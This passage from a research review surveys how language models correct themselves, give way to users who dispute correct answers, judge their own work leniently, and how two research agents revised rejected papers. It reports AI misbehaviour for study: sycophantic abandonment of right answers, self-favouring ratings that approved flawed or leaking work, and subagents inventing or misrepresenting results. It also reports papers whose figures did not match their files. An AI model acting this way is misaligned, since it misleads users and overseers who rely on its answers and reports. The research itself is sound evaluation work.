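Chance could explain the small changes in the last three rows. The logic puzzles ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies a formula. Such a set is hard to find but easy to check, and the models changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones. On the exam, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned more than a quarter of its right answers. Among the reasoning problems, review also tended to help most with the types whose answers are easiest to check.

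Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing. They also did not compare review with a majority vote over the same number of answers, so Huang and colleagues' third complaint still applies. The models in the table date from 2025, and stronger ones have since come out. Still, most of a research paper is more like the exam than the logic puzzles. A model can check that the numbers in the text match the results file, but the invented chatbot paper would have passed that check.

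Part of an apparent gain may also come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. A first answer can be right but written in a form that the scoring program cannot parse, and a second attempt may only fix the format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates such format repairs from changes of content, and warns that in small and mid-sized models a format repair can be mistaken for a change of content.

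Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, already review some of their work without being asked. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight of them did after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. They collected 3,427 solutions from each model and used another model to find each point where the working reached a candidate answer. Over 90% of the later reconsiderations kept the same answer or replaced one correct version with another. For most models, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This extra work took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reconsidered more on easy problems than on hard ones. The method counts only what happens after the first complete answer, so it misses any mistakes a model caught earlier.

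A strong model's remaining mistakes may also be the hardest to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models, a DeepSeek model with 94% of its answers right, repaired 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8%. The comparison is shaky because the DeepSeek model made few errors. At 94% accuracy, a review that repairs 16.7% of errors lowers the score if it changes more than about 1% of the right answers to wrong ones. The same experiment also showed that a model can detect an error and still fail to repair it. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but repaired only about a third as many.

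### The same error in a different place

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model that leaves an error uncorrected is unable to recognise it or has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Chat models read conversations in which hidden labels mark what the user wrote and what the model wrote, so Tsui could attribute the same wrong statement to either one. In one version, the statement appeared in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. In the other, it appeared in the user's message and the model replied to it. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply evidently knows enough to correct it.

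Tsui's benchmark has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers attached, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with a planted mistake, and 448 solutions in which a language model had made a real mistake. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as the proportion by which a model's accuracy falls when the error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 21/60). The average across 14 openly available models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

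When Tsui added the word "Wait" straight after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training conversations, which show polished answers and almost never show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Most of those examples contain no words like "wait" or "hold on", while a typical example in the training data produced by reasoning models contains dozens.

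These figures come from planted errors, which are often easy to see. Tsui also collected models' own uncorrected errors and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They knew enough to catch at least that many, but the result suggests that presenting a model's real mistakes as the user's will not expose most of them. The benchmark's two versions also differ both in who appears to have written the error and in whether the model is midway through a reply or starting a new one. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to the error's role in the conversation and makes no claim about authorship.

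Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar experiment in which they asked the model to check its work. They left a wrong step in the model's recorded reasoning and added an exact copy of it, labelled as a user's message, the output of a tool or a stored memory. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to point out the error. The largest rise was from 0% to 93%. Each combination had only 30 problems, so the individual figures are imprecise. Some of the effect also comes from setting the wrong step apart from the surrounding text, whatever its label. One small reasoning model, gpt-oss-20B, pointed out 77% of the errors unaided and did not improve significantly.

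The relabelling did not make the models' final answers more accurate. Many models had already worked out the right answer without mentioning that an earlier step was wrong. This is harmless in a quiz, where only the final answer counts. But a research agent that changes course without saying so can produce a correct final analysis and still leave a wrong claim in the abstract it wrote earlier.

### Whether models go easy on their own work

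One bias that could make a model a lenient judge of itself is self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own text over someone else's. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier research. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to favouring that writing. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, since models give higher marks to text they find predictable, and their own text is very predictable to them. Other researchers found that models also favour the output of related models. Self-preference is hard to interpret, though, as a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better.

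Khullar and colleagues had ten models write code and carry out tasks on a computer, then rate the results. They kept the work identical and changed only where it appeared. In one condition, the model rated the work in the same reply or in its next one. In the other, the work appeared in a user's message in a new session. Self-attribution bias is the difference between the two ratings.

For the coding tasks, the researchers tested which pieces of code worked, then measured how often the model rated a randomly chosen working piece above a randomly chosen broken one. It did so 99% of the time when rating the code in a new session, 92% when rating it in a later reply, and 89% when rating it in the same reply that produced it. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for broken code. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code containing a security flaw that someone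 had tricked it into writing. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but at 0 after apparently leaking it itself. More reasoning did not consistently improve the ratings.

Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference. In a new session, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the code to the same model, to another model or to nobody. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the code and reviewed it in the same conversation. When the code came from another model, the conversational format did not lower the figure, which was again 99%, so a developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on other models' code will think it more reliable than it is.

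A fresh instance removes this bias but not the blind spots that every copy of the model shares. Researchers can measure the effect of authorship by moving the same work into a new session of the same model, as Khullar and colleagues did. To measure shared blind spots, they would also give the work to a different model in a new session and count the errors that only that model finds. None of these experiments makes the second comparison properly. Tsui's results on naturally occurring errors hint at shared blind spots, because the models missed about nine in ten of these errors even in a user's message, where their own authorship was no longer apparent. However, some of those errors may have been too hard for any model of that generation. Familiarity could also persist in a new session, since the text is just as predictable to the model there.

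A second model can improve an answer, but a reviewer much weaker than the model that wrote it can do more harm than good, even when no user insists that the answer is wrong. Reitich had two small models, Mistral and Llama 3.2, solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing each other's working. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, while Llama's fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. In a separate test, Llama revised 357 of its own working programs. It broke 28 of them when working alone and 100 when it also had material from Mistral.

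### Training models to correct themselves

If models rarely correct themselves because their training seldom showed or rewarded self-correction, developers can change the training, usually through reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to each question, a program scores them, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. Developers teach self-correction by having the model revise its answers and scoring the revisions too.

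*MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to revise the code it writes to reproduce a chart. The first stage generates several revisions of one first attempt, so any difference in score comes from the revision alone. The second stage trains both attempts together and can add a bonus when the revision is better than the original. A bonus alone would reward the model for starting badly, which is a good reason to score the first attempt as well. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) instead adds a reward for correctly judging whether an answer is right. The training alternates between writing answers and judging the ones just written.

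Researchers disagree somewhat about whether self-correction requires reinforcement learning. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), reviewing earlier systems such as SCoRe and S2R, credits reinforcement learning, rather than training on examples to imitate, with making self-correction usable. But Tsui cut a small Llama model's blind spot by 76% by training it on just 5,306 examples containing corrections. These findings may be compatible, because the examples came from reasoning models, which developers usually train with reinforcement learning. Tsui's result also concerns planted errors, which are easier to fix than most real ones.

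Training on corrections may also help mainly by improving a model's first answers, rather than its ability to repair them. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that were all correct but contained different amounts of reconsideration. The versions trained on the most reconsideration scored about 4 percentage points higher than those trained on the least. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better repairs. The training therefore did little to help the models correct the mistakes they still made.

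A model that corrects itself more often is not necessarily more accurate. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compares several training methods on mathematics problems. The method it proposes produced fewer corrections than some of the others but higher accuracy. This is consistent with the formula when a model changes right answers as well as wrong ones. A developer who rewarded a research agent for visible self-correction could therefore get many retractions without reducing errors.

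All these methods need a dependable score, so they mostly use mathematics and code tasks, whose outcomes can be graded. No comparable score exists for whether an abstract overstates its results, which makes it uncertain how much of the training carries over to research claims.

### Using feedback from outside

Research agents seldom have to rely on rereading their work alone, since their tools return error messages and test results, but they still have to act on this feedback. *CCTU* (2026) gave models detailed automated feedback on rules they had broken while using software tools. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 65% of these violations, while OpenAI's o3 fixed only 19%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that checks whether the web links in their citations work. Only 0.6% of GPT-5.1's final links were dead. The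 smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

A failed experiment is harder to deal with than a dead link because its cause isn't obvious. A flat result could come from a bug in the code, a measure that can't detect the effect, or a false hypothesis. Many agents read the logs, write one explanation and act on it. In *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue that this leads agents to keep adjusting settings in a wrongly designed experiment, or to abandon an idea that only needed a better test.

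When an experiment produces no measurements, the SAGE system sends it for code repair. For other failures, the model proposes three to five possible causes and must cite evidence from the run for each. A separate critic, prompted to be sceptical, scores how serious and well supported each cause is. Fixed rules then turn the top-scoring cause into an action, such as changing the method, redesigning the experiment or dropping the hypothesis. To guard against something close to a false retraction, SAGE may refine the work but may not discard the hypothesis if the experiment ran properly and found a weak or negative effect.

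Ma and colleagues compared SAGE with the same agent using ordinary reflection on 12 research topics. SAGE obtained usable measurements on 11 topics and the simpler agent on five. Two of the simpler agent's failures were due to technical faults unrelated to its reasoning. Without those two topics, SAGE succeeded on nine of ten and the simpler agent on five. The comparison covers the whole recovery procedure, including the code repairs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from considering several causes. On the one topic where SAGE obtained no usable measurements, it wrote no paper, while the simpler agent wrote one with unsupported claims.

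The papers were still poor. An AI reviewer applying the standards of a major conference gave them 2 or 3 out of 10. SAGE compares every number in a results table with the recorded measurements and blanks out any that do not match, but it does not check the surrounding text this way. Some papers quoted numbers in the text that were missing from their tables, and one named a dataset that the experiment did not use.

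## Experiments in which a user disputes a correct answer

The review prompts described so far were neutral, but a supervisor who reads an agent's draft often takes a side, and may doubt a result without giving a reason. To study the effect of such doubt, researchers use the same kind of questions but have a simulated user dispute the model's first answer before it gives a final one. The objection may be no more than "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This contains no evidence, so a model that drops a correct answer in response is being sycophantic. Some models also correct a wrong answer when challenged, so a fair test has to count changes in both directions.

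### The first experiments

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested how five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta respond when a user disputes a correct answer. The assistants sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones, even when they had stated high confidence in the first answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, though it did not always change its answer.

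Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, ran 67,640 conversations in which a user questioned the model's answer, using ten models and seven kinds of task. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. The drop varied with the wording, from 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" to 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the changes weren't random. Accuracy still fell, mostly because the models had started with more right answers than wrong ones.

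### Newer models

The newest models are much less likely to give in to a user who simply insists. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) uses engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that support roofs and bridges. A model sees a student's correct solution and the student's claim that it is wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work in 98.5% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 96.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. A model may reject correct work because it can't solve the problem, so the benchmark also measures how often each model rejects correct solutions to problems it had already solved. The proprietary models did so 12.4% of the time overall, with rates from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

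Models give in more often when an objection has some content. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while a false counter-claim changed 15–34%. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that small open models followed the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the objection named a particular answer. On the probability exercises in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a wrong answer with a plausible justification lowered models' performance by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for two other ways of suggesting a wrong answer. The justifications were real mistakes by other models, so they are much like what a confused colleague might write.

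In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an argument without a disagreeing user. They had models write arguments for wrong options, then showed those arguments to new sessions that had just answered correctly. The seven models dropped between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 dropping 23.4%. The rate rose for every model when the prompt said that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session, reaching 30.4% for GPT-5.1. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning, so these rates may be higher than in normal use. If the effect carries over to research agents, a mistaken critique from a fresh instance may do more damage when the agent learns that it came from the same model.

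Two models that change their answers at similar rates can respond to objections quite differently. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven models, with and without the objection, to allow for answers that would have changed anyway. Six of the models also did arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through many rounds. When a user objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to at least 70% under four of the six polite objections, and 85–94% of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one transcript it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new, wrong value.

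Evidence is mixed on whether a bare objection can improve a model's answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that bare objections make models abandon right answers but do not lead them to correct wrong ones. However, Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, shows that the result can depend on how much the model may write before its final answer. With at most 96 tokens, the small open model Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers on a broad set of exam questions, and the objection slightly lowered its accuracy. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43%, and the objection raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The share of right answers it abandoned rose less, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Lee tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, but the result is a good reason to distrust tests that require an immediate answer.

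### Long conversations

A supervisor can also keep objecting. *SPINE* (2026) measures how often models give way over many turns, counting only cases in which the model first stated the correct position. Models resisted better when users pushed them to endorse something unethical than when users defended a factual mistake. A dispute over a research finding is much more like the second case. *SPINE* offers the plausible explanation that developers train models to refuse harmful requests but don't give them comparable training in defending correct facts against a persistent user.

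More capable models seem to resist pressure better. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, found that larger models gave way up to 81.4% less than smaller ones in the same family, and models built for reasoning up to 21.6% less than their counterparts. But a model can still reach the right answer in its reasoning and then give a wrong one. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), this was the most common failure of strong reasoning models over eight turns of pressure. A research agent's log might therefore contain a sound defence of a claim that the agent has just withdrawn.

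### What a retraction under pressure is worth

Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and its supervisor disputes all 100. If the agent retracts 60% of the wrong claims and 40% of the right ones, it withdraws 12 wrong claims and 32 right ones (false retractions), so only 27% of the retracted claims (12 of 44) were wrong. If it instead retracts 5% of the right claims, it still withdraws 12 wrong claims but only 4 right ones, so 75% of the retracted claims (12 of 16) were wrong.

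The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds that a retracted claim is wrong = odds before the challenge × (share of wrong claims retracted ÷ share of right claims retracted)

Before the challenge, the odds that a claim is wrong are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A retraction by the first agent multiplies these odds by 1.5, and one by the second multiplies them by 12. If an agent retracts right and wrong claims equally often, a retraction multiplies the odds by 1, so neither its retractions nor its refusals to retract give any information about whether a claim is wrong. Of the 56 claims the first agent keeps, 8 (14%) are wrong, which is only slightly better than the original 20%.

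Published rates allow the same calculation for real models. The last column of this table follows from the other three.

| Model and test | Wrong at first | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Changed answers that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, seven tasks (Laban and colleagues) | 11.6% | 30.3% | 10.4% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B, exam questions, short replies (Lee) | 34.2% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 43% |
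| Qwen3-4B, exam questions, long replies (Lee) | 34.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions, long replies (Lee) | 14.1% | 49.6% | 3.6% | 69% |
| OLMo-2 7B, science questions, long replies (Lee) | 23.4% | 36.8% | 12.8% | 47% |

Lee's rates leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so the last four figures are slightly too low. GPT-4 was nearly three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but most of the answers it changed had been right because few of its original answers were wrong.

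A supervisor can learn more by asking what changed the agent's mind. A rerun that produces a different number is better evidence about the claim than an apology, which is mainly evidence about the agent. When Sonnet 4.6 showed its recalculation in a reply, it usually ended with the correct answer.

### Why models give way

The usual explanation is that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer ones that agree with the user. Developers commonly use preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the "preference model", learns to predict which one they would choose. The developers then train the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly. If raters favour agreement, the assistant is rewarded for agreeing.

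Sharma and colleagues found evidence at both stages. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features, then tested which features predicted the human choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though raters also preferred truthful answers, and no single feature changed the odds of being chosen by much. The preference model for Claude 2 favoured a persuasive reply that endorsed a misconception over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually favoured it, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false reply 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because each false reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

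In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, a public example of the problem. According to techyes.pages.dev's *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward, and said this may have weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that its automated tests and user trials had looked good, while some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

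Two papers from late 2026 suggest that preference training only partly explains sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separated two behaviours in 13 versions of open models. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the prompt, but they rarely dropped an answer when a user objected. Dropping an answer after an objection appeared in every version with later training.

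The papers don't fully agree, since Yang and colleagues found that text-prediction models also abandoned many right answers when met with objections. Those objections escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, so the results may partly reflect the deference that Yao and colleagues treat separately. Both papers cast doubt on whether better raters alone would solve the problem, at least in these open models. The largest companies do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to run the same test.

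It is also unclear whether models give way to please the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told four recent models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim swayed the models by a similar amount in both cases. The models also followed false claims from experts and reference works, more often than they followed the user's. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models have a useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information, but that they become sycophantic when they give an unsupported assertion too much weight. Preference training could still have helped create this habit, even if models do not adjust it to the audience.

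### Doubt and praise from a supervisor

A supervisor's opinion could lead a research agent to drop a sound finding that the supervisor doubts, or to keep an overstated one that the supervisor likes. The experiments above test the first error, but on exam questions, arithmetic and students' work, not on findings that an agent spent days producing. An agent with logs and code has more evidence to defend its findings than a model has when answering a quiz, but the questions it faces are also less clear-cut. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion moved models about 40 percentage points more when a model's own answers were close to evenly split than when it always gave the same answer. Deciding whether an effect is large enough to mention in the abstract is probably more like the questions on which a model's answers were split.

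The second direction is mostly inferred from related behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. *BrokenMath* (2025) asks models to prove false theorems, and GPT-5 attempted a proof in 29% of cases, according to *It agrees because you pushed back*. In both tests the user supplied the doubtful material, whereas an agent's overstated finding is its own.

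Huang and Zhang came closer by having a user endorse the model's answer. They put an answer into the conversation that the model gave in only a minority of its attempts, and the endorsement made eight of ten models less likely to abandon it. But the questions were moral ones without an agreed answer, so the result does not show that models hold on to errors. A direct test would put an overstated finding in an agent's own draft, have the supervisor praise the finding, and count how often the agent still corrected the abstract. In the invented chatbot paper, a supervisor's delight at the fall from 30% to 12% would give the agent a reason to leave out the refusals.

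### Reducing sycophancy without creating stubbornness

Laban and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on conversations in which the assistant holds its ground, and this cut its loss of accuracy under challenge by 60%. A model trained this way may also learn to reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for this by having a user tentatively suggest the right answer to questions that models had got wrong. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4–46.7% of these corrections. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve how the model reasons about a suggestion, kept acceptance between 64.8% and 79.6% while still reducing sycophancy.

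Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off in current models. Claude Opus 5 was much less likely than Claude Sonnet 5 to adopt a user's suggestion (21% of the time, compared with 78%). But Opus also adopted only 27% of suggestions from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Prompts warning the models against deferring to the user also made them less likely to adopt the trustworthy source's suggestions, even though the prompts mentioned only the user.

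Changing a model's internal activity directly has had similar results. In Qwen3-4B, Lee found a setting that cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, leaving accuracy unchanged. Lee also tried pushing the model to keep an answer only if it was judged right, and in some versions to change it otherwise. This raised accuracy by 6.9 points when the judgments were perfect, but by at most 0.4 points when they were estimates. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that giving way to pressure and responding to evidence rely on overlapping parts of the models it studied. Its attempt to separate them brought only modest gains, which varied by model.

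Some measures that require fewer resources look promising, though nobody has shown that they work for research agents. Hong and colleagues reduced sycophancy in debates by up to 63.8% by having the model adopt a third-person perspective. Lee's results favour letting a model finish reasoning before it has to answer. Developers need to test any remedy with both valid and invalid objections. Sinha (2026) tested seven assistants with both kinds in *SycoBench-600* and found that a model's willingness to change its answer did not by itself mean that it could tell a correct suggestion from an incorrect one.

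## Two agents that revised their papers after repeated rejection

A reviewer who points out a real flaw, unlike a user who merely insists that an answer is wrong, gives an agent a reason to change its work, and the agent then has to decide how much to redo. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, followed two agents through days of this kind of criticism. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question of a research paper that is not yet public and ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

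### The task and the grades

Both questions came from submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was whether developers could separately control a language model's personality traits, such as formality or caution, using the changes that training makes to its weights. Training on cheerful text, for example, produces one such change, and developers would need to be able to measure and combine the changes for different traits. The other question was how to detect a loss of accuracy in TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as hospital records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that used a feature particular to this type of model and went off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed harmlessly.

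Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model use a computer and delegate tasks to subagents, which are separate sessions. Each had $3,000 of model use, a further budget for graphics processors, and six days. The researchers added the sixth day after both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject". This reviewer was a subagent that saw only the finished paper and NeurIPS's review form. The agents also had instructions to consult three outside AI reviewers: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink.

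The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept"), David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper a 2, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper a 1. Both graders knew an AI had written the paper, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Anonymous conference reviewers would avoid this bias, but their verdicts are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

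### What the agents did with the criticism

In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also found many of the flaws that the human experts later named:

| Paper | Human expert | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The five traits "appear hand-picked" | The traits are "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personality | The main measure is "weak and potentially circular" | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
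| TabPFN | A few failed attempts do not show that nothing works | Six failed statistics do "not establish no advantage" |
| TabPFN | The agent rewrote a competing method whose code was public | Beating a rewritten version is "weaker than beating released code" |

The reviewer was worse at ranking these flaws. It listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Its verdicts, usually "Weak Reject", were also milder than the experts' and could suggest that a paper needed only a little more work. Kirgis and colleagues think better-calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change their approach. They also caution that the verdicts alone don't show that the reviewer can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have rejected them too. The actual reviewer's agreement with the experts about particular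 flaws is better evidence.

The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also ran some new experiments. For example, after a first review gave the personality paper 3 out of 10, the agent ran several stronger tests that the reviewer had demanded. But neither agent went back and chose a new approach. The TabPFN agent had tried and dropped six approaches in its first fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no alarm of the requested kind could work, and then went through ten rounds of review that each returned "Weak Reject". Africa wrote in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

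Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of resources does not explain this. Either could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents to start again. The researchers had also barred the agents from writing in the first 48 hours to make them explore for longer, but a subagent could lift this ban by rating the exploration as sufficient. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

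The instructions may be partly to blame, since they required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing. The study's coauthors disagree about the underlying cause. Some describe a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early conclusion. The agents' own reviews named the flaws, so failure to notice them was probably not the obstacle. It is less clear whether the agents could have designed a better study if told to discard the draft and start over. Repeating the experiment with that instruction would help separate the explanations.

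### Which reviewer to believe

The Stanford reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the other reviewers were much less favourable. One commented that a draft "reads as a converted internal document". Both agents gave the Stanford reviewer's verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. One agent never used refine.ink, the strongest of the outside reviewers, even though the researchers had already paid for a review.

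The Stanford reviewer's approval was weak evidence of quality. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the reviewer on 200 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, another leading AI conference. The reviewer gives no explicit decision, so they judged from each review whether it amounted to an acceptance. By their count, the reviewer accepted 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted and 52% of those ICLR had rejected.

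ICLR accepts about 32 of every 100 submissions. At these rates, the Stanford reviewer would accept about 24 of those 32 and about 35 of the other 68. Its approval therefore raises the chance that a paper is good enough for ICLR only from 32% to 41% (24 of 59), which is a poor reason to discount rejections from several other reviewers.

Agents may also find it easier to satisfy AI reviewers with caveats than with better research. Zhang and colleagues had three agents write 117 papers, none of which reached the standard of a top conference. The AI reviewers gave credit for honesty about negative results where human reviewers would not have. An agent revising its paper for such reviewers can therefore gain credit by admitting a weakness, which takes much less work than removing it.

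### Claims the agents gave up and errors they caught

The agents were more careful about reporting their results accurately. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. Before the experiment, most of the collaborators they surveyed had expected some cherry-picking. Instead, the agents started with attractive claims and dropped any that the results contradicted.

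The clearest example is in the personality project. The agent's method changed a model's weights, while a rival method, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity as it runs. The agent compared the two methods with the same training budget. The result overturned the paper's headline claim, and the agent conceded in the final version that changing the weights was no better. It could have avoided this correction by not running the test.

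When the TabPFN agent repeated its experiment on a second model, the result seemed to reverse its negative finding. The agent then checked its statistics and found a mistake. This seems scrupulous, because a positive result would have made the paper easier to publish, but the result also contradicted the conclusion the agent had committed to. Unexpected results tend to attract more scrutiny, so an error that supported the paper would have been a harder test.

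Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The coordinating agent, which had explicit instructions to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five before they reached the final drafts. This was a self-audit, since the coordinating agent was another session of the same model. These errors are fairly easy to check, because a reported result can be compared with the record. The researchers and the agent could both have missed other misreports.

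Two accurately reported papers do not establish that agents usually report their results accurately. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, 31% of the papers by Claude Code, which ran the older Opus 4.6, contained results or settings that did not match the underlying files. The rate was 5% for OpenAI's Codex and 77% for Moonshot's Kimi Code.

### Whether a caveat corrects a claim

Nguyen called the TabPFN paper's honesty "commendable" and wrote that it did an excellent job of stating its limitations, but still gave it the lowest possible score. Nguyen's main objection was to one of the paper's central claims. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". The agent's own reviewer had raised the same objection, but the agent kept the claim.

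The agent could have corrected this claim without new experiments by writing that six particular signals had failed on the data it tried. That narrower claim is probably true, since Nguyen had also found in earlier work that such signals don't work. But it would have been a minor result, and a top conference might still have rejected the paper. The experts' scores combine whether a paper's claims are accurate with whether they are worth publishing. Accuracy is more urgent for people who act on the research. A hospital that might keep looking for an alarm after reading that six signals failed may stop if it reads that no alarm of this kind can work.

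Other flaws can't be fixed by rewording. The personality agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. Adding a caveat would alert readers to this, but they still couldn't tell from the score whether a model had become, say, more cautious. To find out, the agent would have had to measure behaviour another way and rerun the comparison.

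Too many caveats can also hide a correction. Africa found the personality paper "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point that it was unclear what the agent had done and found. The agent's own reviewer complained of "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". A reasonable standard is that a caveat corrects a claim only if readers who skip the limitations section would still believe something the evidence supports. The personality agent's concession about activation steering meets this standard, but the TabPFN agent's list of limitations does not, because the claim that no signal could work was still among the paper's main contributions.

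### A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models

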